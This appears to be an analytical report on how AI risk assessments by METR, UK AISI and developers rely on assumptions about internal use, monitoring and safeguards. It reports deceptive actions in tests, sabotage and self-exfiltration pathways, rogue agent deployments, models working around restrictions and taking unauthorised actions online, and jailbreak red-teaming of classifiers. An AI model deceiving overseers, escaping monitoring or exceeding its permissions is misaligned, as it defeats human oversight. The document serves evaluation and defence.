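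Anthropic also described one safeguard as temporary. Because of the model's hacking abilities, it had set its filters to leave a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its protections) while it worked on blocking fewer harmless requests. The September card's assessment of cyberattack risk therefore relies on a premise that will probably change.

### An open-weight model: gpt-oss-120b

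OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer vet them, monitor what they do or add a filter. OpenAI therefore could not support a low estimate of risk by saying that only its customers would use the model, and had to ask what a capable attacker could modify the model to do.

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety framework. METR reviewed the method and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. METR assessed the quality of the experiment, which is a more limited task than estimating the risk of the release.

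The conclusion relied on almost no promises about deployment, and OpenAI's later decisions about its own products cannot invalidate it. It did depend on the assumption that outsiders would not get much more capability out of the model than OpenAI's own researchers had. That assumption seems reasonable for the near term, since OpenAI knows its training methods better than anyone, but it gets weaker with time because anyone who has the weights can try again with better methods.

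### Reports that stop short of a risk conclusion

Many evaluators publish findings about a model's behaviour or ability and leave others to judge the risk. In its work on GPT-5, for example, Apollo Research ran more than 4,600 samples in over 180 test environments. The reasoning model took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of samples, compared with 8% for o3. The rate was 28% for a version trained to comply with every request.

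In one test, which pressed GPT-5 to falsify records, how often it acted covertly depended heavily on its instructions. With a weak goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, it did so 3.4% of the time. When the instructions named a single goal as the only measure of success, the figure was 20.7%. How often GPT-5 deceives people in practice must therefore depend partly on how customers word their instructions, which Apollo Research could not observe. The evidence on ordinary use came from OpenAI, which reported that its own monitor had flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in a representative set of conversations. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests aim to provoke deception and that their rates should not be applied to ordinary use. Apollo Research said only that it expected failures of this kind to be about as serious as those of other leading models.

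SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that GPT-5 with its protections on refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer and more agentic tests, but rarely or never refused in its standard question sets. OpenAI said that its system-level filters covered 100% of production traffic for the reasoning models. The refusals SecureBio saw are consistent with that claim, but they come from its own test accounts, and "production traffic" presumably excludes use by OpenAI's staff.

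The government institutes are the most explicit about the limits of their findings. UK AISI wrote in its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations that its tests are not comprehensive safety assessments and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". In late 2024, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025). The two institutes cautioned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether either model was safe or fit for release.

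An evaluator that reports only what a model did in its tests makes no assumption about access, so a wider release cannot make the report wrong. But a developer may cite the report to support its own statement that the risk is low. That statement rests on the developer's assumptions about deployment, and readers may think the evaluator made a judgement about risk that it declined to make.

### The statements side by side

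In the table, "effect" means how far the conclusion would probably change if the statement were false.

| Report | Deployment statement | Checked? | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | No risk-relevant change to the tools and permissions of later models | No; it concerned the future | Large for the margin; small for GPT-5 itself |
| OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b, with METR reviewing the method | None about access; outsiders will not get much more out of the weights than OpenAI did | Partly, by OpenAI's own fine-tuning | Large |
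| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety work, and some humans oversee security-critical uses | No; assumed true | Small for research automation; larger for evidence tampering |
| The same report | Similar models in internal use for up to 60 days | METR's guess, then confidential information from OpenAI | Moderate; ten more weeks could bring the forecast to 20 hours |
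| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI monitors internal use extensively and shares incidents | Not through the API | Small for ability; large for the reassurance about misalignment |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | How far AI had already sped up Anthropic's research | Not by testing the model | Large for the question about the past |
| Apollo Research on GPT-5, August 2025 | None; OpenAI supplied the figures on ordinary use | No | None for the test results |
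| Joint British and American tests, late 2024 | None | Does not apply | No risk conclusion to change |

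## What do assessments assume about a model's use inside the company?

In November 2025 METR took OpenAI's word that its staff did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work and that some humans oversaw the model's security-critical uses. These assurances mattered little for a model of that ability but would matter much more for a stronger one. Anthropic has written several long reports on the risks from internal use, and METR has reviewed several of them.

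### Work, permissions, review and monitoring

To judge this risk, an evaluator needs to know what work the model does. An agent that writes training code, tests other models or helps choose the next experiment has much more influence over future AI systems than one that maintains the company website. The evaluator also needs to know which systems the model can read or change, and how much computing power it can use without approval. An agent that can start large jobs on the company's chips could in principle run copies of itself there.

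The amount of human review also matters, because permission to propose a change is much less dangerous when a person reads the change before it takes effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production codebases, which is a lot for people to read closely.

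Finally, the evaluator needs to know how much of the model's activity the company monitors, and which activity it doesn't. Suppose monitors cover 90% of what the agents do and flag 80% of the harmful actions they see. They would catch 72% of harmful actions, and three separate harmful actions would all go undetected about 2% of the time. Both figures assume that harmful actions are spread evenly across the agents' activity. If the unmonitored 10% is a single team's agents, and all the harmful actions come from them, the monitors catch nothing, however often those agents act.

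Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In it, the company says it would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in checking their work. The likelihood would be higher if models routinely handled large technical workflows with very little oversight, as senior engineers do. It would then depend on how prone the models were to misbehave and how closely the company watched them.

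Anthropic has since suggested measuring some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin as saying that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. That figure is hard to use without knowing what leading a task involves and whether a person checks the result.

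### The 2025 pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic released a trial version of the kind of report it expected to need for more capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and found it very low but not fully negligible. Nothing in Anthropic's policy depended on the result, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that the report's main subject, Claude Opus 4, fell short of the level of ability at which the policy would call for such an argument.

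The report covers nine risk pathways, and seven of them run through the developer itself. A model could:

- deliberately do poor work across safety research (known as sandbagging)
- sabotage a particular safety project
- leave hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- poison the training data of later models
- leak information to harm the developer
- copy itself out of the company and operate alone
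- keep an unauthorised copy running inside the company

The other two pathways are sabotage of research at other well-resourced AI developers and sabotage of decisions within major governments.

Anthropic listed the factors that would reduce the risk on each pathway. For all the pathways, it also claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. These three claims are about the model, so they would have remained true if Anthropic had given Opus 4 more work or more permissions. Anthropic also argued that the conclusion applied to later models within a stated scope. METR agreed, and accepted that Claude Opus 4.1 fell within that scope. It based this partly on information that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, so readers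 cannot repeat the check.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's overall conclusion and lists nine minor and three significant issues, none of which METR thought would overturn it. Two of the significant issues are about whether the model could hide bad intentions, or recognise a test, without showing it in its written reasoning. The third is that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to cause harm, for two pathways in particular: sabotage of specific safety projects and poisoning of training data. METR wrote that the complexity needed probably depended heavily on Anthropic's precautions, and that current systems could conceivably carry out sabotage if the company took none. The model's limited ability was therefore reassuring only assuming that Anthropic had made sabotage difficult.

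METR also thought Anthropic had paid too little attention to the model's influence over the direction of safety work, as opposed to its ability to run experiments or write code. Many descriptions of internal use have the same gap. Even if people review every line a model writes, the model's advice can still determine which projects the team pursues.

### What METR asked Anthropic to confirm

METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and later published the checklist without Anthropic's answers. Most items concern training, the model's written reasoning, and whether METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's full ability. None covers who will have access to the model, inside or outside the company, or what staff use it for.

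In one item that comes close, METR asks Anthropic to confirm that the model has no surprising affordances that METR doesn't know about and that would substantially affect its dangerous abilities. METR's examples are new ways of spending more computing power on an answer, learning during use, and a scratchpad shared between many copies. These would all make the model more capable, whereas a password to a live server would make it more dangerous without making it more capable.

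METR had other ways to learn about internal use. It read the report without Anthropic's redactions, obtained further evidence about the accuracy of the monitors, and asked follow-up questions. The omission on access also mattered less because Opus 4 was already publicly available. But the pathways through other AI developers and governments depend on which of them use the model and for what, and a developer can tell an evaluator only part of that. The next month, OpenAI did tell METR about its internal reliance on a model and human oversight of it.

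The answers METR received were mostly hard to check. METR got permission to interview staff who had not seen their employer's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic corrected an answer about training after METR asked for more detail, and then revised parts of the report. Nobody suggested that the original answer was dishonest. A company could make a similar mistake when it describes who uses a model and for what.

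### Four companies in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about the model's abilities, the company's internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at each public release.

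METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents had the means to start one, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed given the company's safeguards. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's security and monitoring.

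METR had the models, so it could test the agents' abilities itself. The agents' opportunities depend on what they can reach and which of them the monitors cover, and METR had to learn most of this from the companies. The main exception was Anthropic, where a METR researcher had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring from inside. The reassuring part of METR's conclusion, that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, rested more on ability, so METR could more easily support it with its own tests. METR expected this part to weaken, because it thought rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

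The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently any time before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether any other company started and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned the redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It stood by its conclusions, but asked for clearer standards on disclosure in future assessments.

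### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic published its update on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it was using the model widely in research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards. Humans were frequently involved in some settings but not in others. The model often worked as an autonomous agent and could use computing resources, but it had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the risk pathways, and that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of them.

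OpenAI's statements the previous November were about its own model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic did not break a promise by using Mythos Preview for security work, and it may have used its models that way in 2025 too. Together, the two accounts show only that one leading developer's description of its internal use can't be assumed to apply to another.

Anthropic's earlier account is a better guide to how quickly internal use can change. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have little to gain by pretending to be less capable, because its unreliability had a "major negative impact" on how widely the company used it and with what affordances. METR disagreed with the argument about motive but did not dispute that unreliability kept the model's role small. Less than eight months after that report's evidence cut-off, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview extensively as an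 autonomous agent. Developers have good reason to give a more reliable model more work and permissions, so the risks from its ability and from its internal use tend to rise together.

Anthropic could not rely on limited permissions, so it based its assessment on how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely the company's monitoring and security were to stop the attempt. It excluded harm through outside use because only a small set of customers had the model. It called the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought posed no significant danger with this model but would be unacceptable with more capable ones. Anthropic tests its monitors, but three days after publication it clarified that one test, of its training monitoring, had covered a key component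 rather than the full system.

Even Mythos Preview's lack of that permission is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may be able to get around a restriction. Anthropic noted that the model's skill in software and hacking made it better at this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. But a statement about permissions describes what the company intended the model to be able to do, and the model may be able to do more.

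### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release.

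Model 2 is deployed only internally. No outside customers can report strange behaviour, and an evaluator cannot point to a record of harmless public use, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review that the company carries out before deploying a model internally. For a model that will never leave the company, the decision to deploy it internally is the only release decision, and it probably deserves as much outside attention as a public launch.

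Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. Several are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The claims that depend most on conditions inside the company are about whether Anthropic could prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. Anthropic considers prevention likely for misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It considers prevention only "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, so there it has to rely mostly on the separate claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic also says that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through internal use. Its defences against internal harm include monitoring, sandboxes, code review and security for the model weights.

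Anthropic also disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports. An evaluator who heard in 2025 that the filters were running could easily have assumed that they covered contractors, who fall between staff and the public.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a similar gap in monitoring that Anthropic disclosed, in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. Mowshowitz was still moderately encouraged, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. If he is right, evaluators should expect some of any developer's statements about internal use to be wrong in places, even those made in good faith.

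### METR's two reviews

METR reviewed two parts of the August report with very different amounts of information. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. Mowshowitz's summary was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers could judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but they could not independently check whether the monitors covered what Anthropic said they covered. Their agreement about the level of risk therefore largely assumes that Anthropic described its internal safeguards accurately.

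METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research. By then, a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

That disagreement did involve an assumption about internal use: how much Anthropic's use of its own models was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its best estimate was only slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up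 of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR's headline finding is that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The threshold uses a different baseline, the pace before AI contributed much to research, and, as Cotra explains, the policy counts only acceleration plausibly due to AI rather than to extra computing power or other inputs. A company could double its pace in a year partly by buying more chips. AI may also have been helping already a year ago, in which case the total acceleration since the threshold's baseline would be larger than the past year's.

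METR had access to the redacted evidence, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, but the redactions leave readers with METR's judgement and little of the evidence for the premise the two organisations disagreed about.

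### How quickly the descriptions go out of date

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports came out two to four months after the period they covered, and Anthropic's internal use of its models kept changing in the meantime.

| Report under review | Period or date covered | METR's review | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | To 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Anthropic released newer models |
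| Automated research, early 2026 | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Anthropic was using Mythos Preview widely by early April |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | To 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal agents |
| Automated research, August 2026 | To 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold |

The clearest case is from early 2026. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a conclusion that covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than any previous model and that its staff were using it widely. METR's latest judgement on Anthropic's automated research therefore did not cover the strongest model then in use there.

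Some changes inside the company make an assessment's conclusion safer. After safety incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some high-risk training and evaluations and added new controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that it had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. This made the August report's description of monitoring out of date about two weeks after publication, and seven weeks before METR's review of the misalignment section appeared. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it had described. Until those controls were in place, an employee could make a statement about internal safeguards false by mistake.

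## What do evaluators assume about safeguards that have not yet shipped?

The filters that Anthropic found missing from its contractors' traffic already existed, but when evaluators assess a model before launch, some of the safeguards that will protect the public may be unfinished or only planned. Much of the evidence at that stage comes from a safeguards-off version that the public will never use.

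### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may be unable to write one or may only have learned to refuse. Evaluators remove the refusals and filters to find out which. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the result determines whether a developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or must rely on its safeguards to make the case.

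Anthropic ran all the hacking tests it reported for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, with the safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit. It succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest generally available model until then. The test environment left out some of Firefox's defences, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model could break into the full browser.

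The tested copy sometimes differs from the released model, though the differences are probably small. For most of its human-run biology trials, Anthropic used an earlier copy trained to answer every request. It did not compare this copy directly with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. UK AISI ran its hacking tests on early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

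Test conditions can differ greatly from public use. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that models in its hacking tests had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet. The researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the cyber safety classifiers, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* counts 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said that none caused real harm and that the conditions did not reflect how the public gets these models. The finding concerns how the models behave without those safeguards, so it matters more to a company running agents on its own network than to someone assessing a chat product.

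A conclusion about the risk of a public product has to account for its safeguards, and can rest mostly on them. Anthropic says that when it has the safeguards needed to keep risk low, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, because the answer then matters less to the conclusion. It treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It still judged the risk low, though not negligible, because of its filters, controls on who is exempt from them, security for the model's weights, and ability to respond quickly to jailbreaks. An evaluator can attack a filter before launch, but nobody can observe how fast the company responds to a jailbreak until one happens.

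### A description, a prototype and the finished product

Sometimes an evaluator has only the developer's description of a safeguard. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations and said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Less than three months later, it released a public model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). An evaluator asked in April about a public release could have learned what Anthropic wanted the safeguards to do, but not how hard they would be to bypass.

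The June launch also relied on plans. Anthropic described a programme that would give vetted users access to the model's biological abilities, but an executive told Axios that there was no clear timeline for wider trusted access. Anthropic also wrote that its protections against well-resourced teams seeking novel weapons were still being developed. It judged that risk low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. The uncertainty seems right because part of the protection did not exist yet.

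Outside evaluators can attack a prototype safeguard while the developer can still change it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the fullest example. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. It had access to unreleased prototypes, model versions without some guardrails, OpenAI's internal policy guidance, and the monitoring models' written reasoning. UK AISI called this depth of access necessary for the work.

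The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tested them again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, and a test of the filters alone would probably have missed them. UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests), and they set off many alarms in the process.

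OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag a criminal who tried what UK AISI's testers did, and that the criminal would eventually lose the account. But OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers so that they could work faster. UK AISI therefore tested whether the monitoring raised flags, and the assumption that someone would act on them came from OpenAI.

Anthropic gave the US and UK governments' institutes early versions of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. Anthropic did not publish the number of weaknesses found or the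 hours spent. It said it had patched one group of weaknesses and was still using a recent jailbreak to improve its defences. It continued to give the institutes its latest systems, so they could in principle retest the fixes, but it did not say which fixes they had retested.

CAISI, the American institute, tested ChatGPT Agent as a finished product. It had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two new vulnerabilities that, combined with another kind of attack, could have let an intruder take over the computer systems the agent could use in a session. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day but did not say whether CAISI tested the fix.

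CAISI found the two vulnerabilities after OpenAI had done its own security testing. Testers of a finished product examine both its parts and the connections between them. Their findings apply to something people are already using, but this also means the public is exposed to any flaws they find.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5. Its classifiers looked for requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to train other models on its answers, and work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5 and gave it only to vetted partners who defend critical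 software.

The two models have the same weights, so any difference in risk comes from access and safeguards. Anthropic reported no hacking scores for Fable 5. It concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently on every hacking benchmark it tried. On one benchmark they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. But benchmark tasks openly call for an exploit, while a criminal has every reason to disguise the request, so the conclusion also depends on how well the classifiers work against people trying to fool them.

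The Firefox scores give a rough idea of how much the overall success rate depends on how often attempts get past the classifiers. Suppose every blocked attempt goes to Opus 4.8 and succeeds 8.8% of the time, while every attempt that gets past the classifiers succeeds 88.4% of the time. The overall rate is 8.8% if no attempts get past, about 13% if one in twenty does, and about 49% if half do.

Anthropic and several outside groups tried to break the hacking safeguards before launch. Many of the outside testers worked on a stand-in, a copy of Opus 4.8 with very similar protections.

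| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single requests within hours; later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Public bug bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
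| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

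Anthropic concluded that breaking the hacking safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Most of the table supports that conclusion for complete attacks. UK AISI's quick success with single requests is less reassuring, as is the gap between its results and the bounty hunters'. The bounty hunters had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, so they faced limits that a well-equipped attacker would not. UK AISI warned that its findings were interim, came from a compressed testing window, and should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. Its tests were still running when Anthropic released the model.

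Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. A weakness in a prototype can thus survive in some form in the finished product, even when the original attack no longer works.

### What changed after release

Anthropic revised Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in the two months after launch.

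| Date in 2026 | Change | Testing of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | The safeguard against building frontier AI models with Fable 5 now passes requests to an Opus model | None listed in the system card's change log |
| 30 June | A new hacking classifier blocks a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, and also flags more harmless requests | Anthropic measured blocking of the reported technique at over 99%; CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |
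| 7 August | A narrower biology classifier cuts the number of requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% | Anthropic's own checks; it mentions no outside retest |

The June 11 entry in the change log covers a safeguard that had been public for two days. Anthropic updated its descriptions of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. The system card cites this safeguard as one reason Fable 5 is unlikely to cause serious harm by sabotaging research at rival AI companies, because the safeguard makes the model less useful to them. Anthropic kept that conclusion after changing the safeguard and listed no new test to support it. The change probably made little difference to the risk, because Anthropic's terms already forbid such use and the conclusion also relies on the model being unlikely to attempt sabotage.

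Anthropic tested the June 30 revision much more thoroughly. The US government had imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic had suspended both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures from their tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

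Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor, meaning that none reached the core harmful behaviours that the classifiers block. This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's interim findings, which included several steps of malicious activity by an agent. Anthropic may have closed those routes by then, or judged the steps too limited to count, but it did not say.

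The August revision is the only one of the three that clearly let more requests through. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, including many that were very likely harmless, because a wide margin made it more confident of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, retrained it, and verified that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. If the new classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the revision removed little protection. But checking that it triggers on known harmful requests doesn't show how well it withstands a determined effort to fool it, and the narrower margin makes testing for that more important.

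In June, Anthropic had promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing when it built them in response to significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. The August change responded to complaints that harmless requests were being blocked, so on a plain reading the promise did not cover it.

The model that received blocked requests had also changed. At launch it was Opus 4.8, and by August biology requests were going to Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable in biology than Fable 5. But whenever Anthropic releases a stronger Opus model, blocked users get a stronger substitute, even if the classifier stays the same. A conclusion that Fable 5 is no more dangerous than Opus 4.8 therefore does not carry over to a version that passes blocked requests to a stronger model.

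Developers tend to launch with broad filters and then narrow them. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced hacking safeguards for Sol that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and promised to reduce the burden on ordinary users over time. Testers at launch are therefore likely to see an unusually cautious version. OpenAI also promised to run continuous automated attacks on the safeguards, and to reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks as people reported them. On 1 September Anthropic released the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again as one model in two forms, so assessments of that model also depend on filters and vetting.

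### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

To say how much risk remains, an evaluator needs to know what five days of expert work means for a criminal. Clymer and colleagues offer a method in their misuse safety case. A paid red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the evaluator records how long each member takes to obtain a given number of answers. The result feeds into this relation:

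p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_off(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests an attacker needs answered, Q is the number the attacker would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. The functions p_safe and p_off give the chance of success in a given amount of time with and without safeguards. An attacker who would need r/Q days without safeguards needs r/Q + E(r) days with them to have the same chance of success.

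Account bans make the red team's times hard to interpret, because a tester who keeps losing accounts learns little about the filters. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave bans off during the main test, much as OpenAI did for UK AISI. They still tell testers when a ban would have happened and add time to their scores. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts.

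Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker needs 60 answers and would make three requests a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. Getting past the filters adds 15 days. The attacker would also lose three accounts, and replacing each takes four days, which brings the total to 47 days. If the company let anyone open a new account in minutes, the total would be about 35 days. An evaluator who tested only the filters could not detect the difference between these two products.

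The estimate for bans assumes that the second team is about as resourceful as real attackers and that the identity checks stay the same. The team's members can't buy stolen identities, so experts have to estimate what illegal methods would save. Clymer and colleagues think one test with such a team is enough for a given set of checks, so a developer that makes signing up easier would need another. OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with UK AISI includes no estimate of how quickly a banned attacker could return.

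The method also requires that the safeguards in the test be no stronger than those in the product. For Fable 5, this would mean showing that the stand-in was at least as easy to beat. Anthropic acknowledged that part of the classifier system differed between the two models. The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, not the well-resourced teams that worried Anthropic most in biology.

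Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer corrects the deployment within one month of identifying a rising risk, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. They chose a month arbitrarily, as a stand-in for however long a developer would need. Developers responded faster in the published cases. OpenAI took one business day over ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic announced its new hacking classifier 18 days after the export controls took effect, with Fable 5 offline for the whole period. Anthropic also plans to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and says it will begin deploying defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

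A month is too slow for attacks that take only days, as some cyberattacks do, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. Their method therefore suits Fable 5's biology safeguards better than its hacking safeguards, which received most of the outside testing described above.

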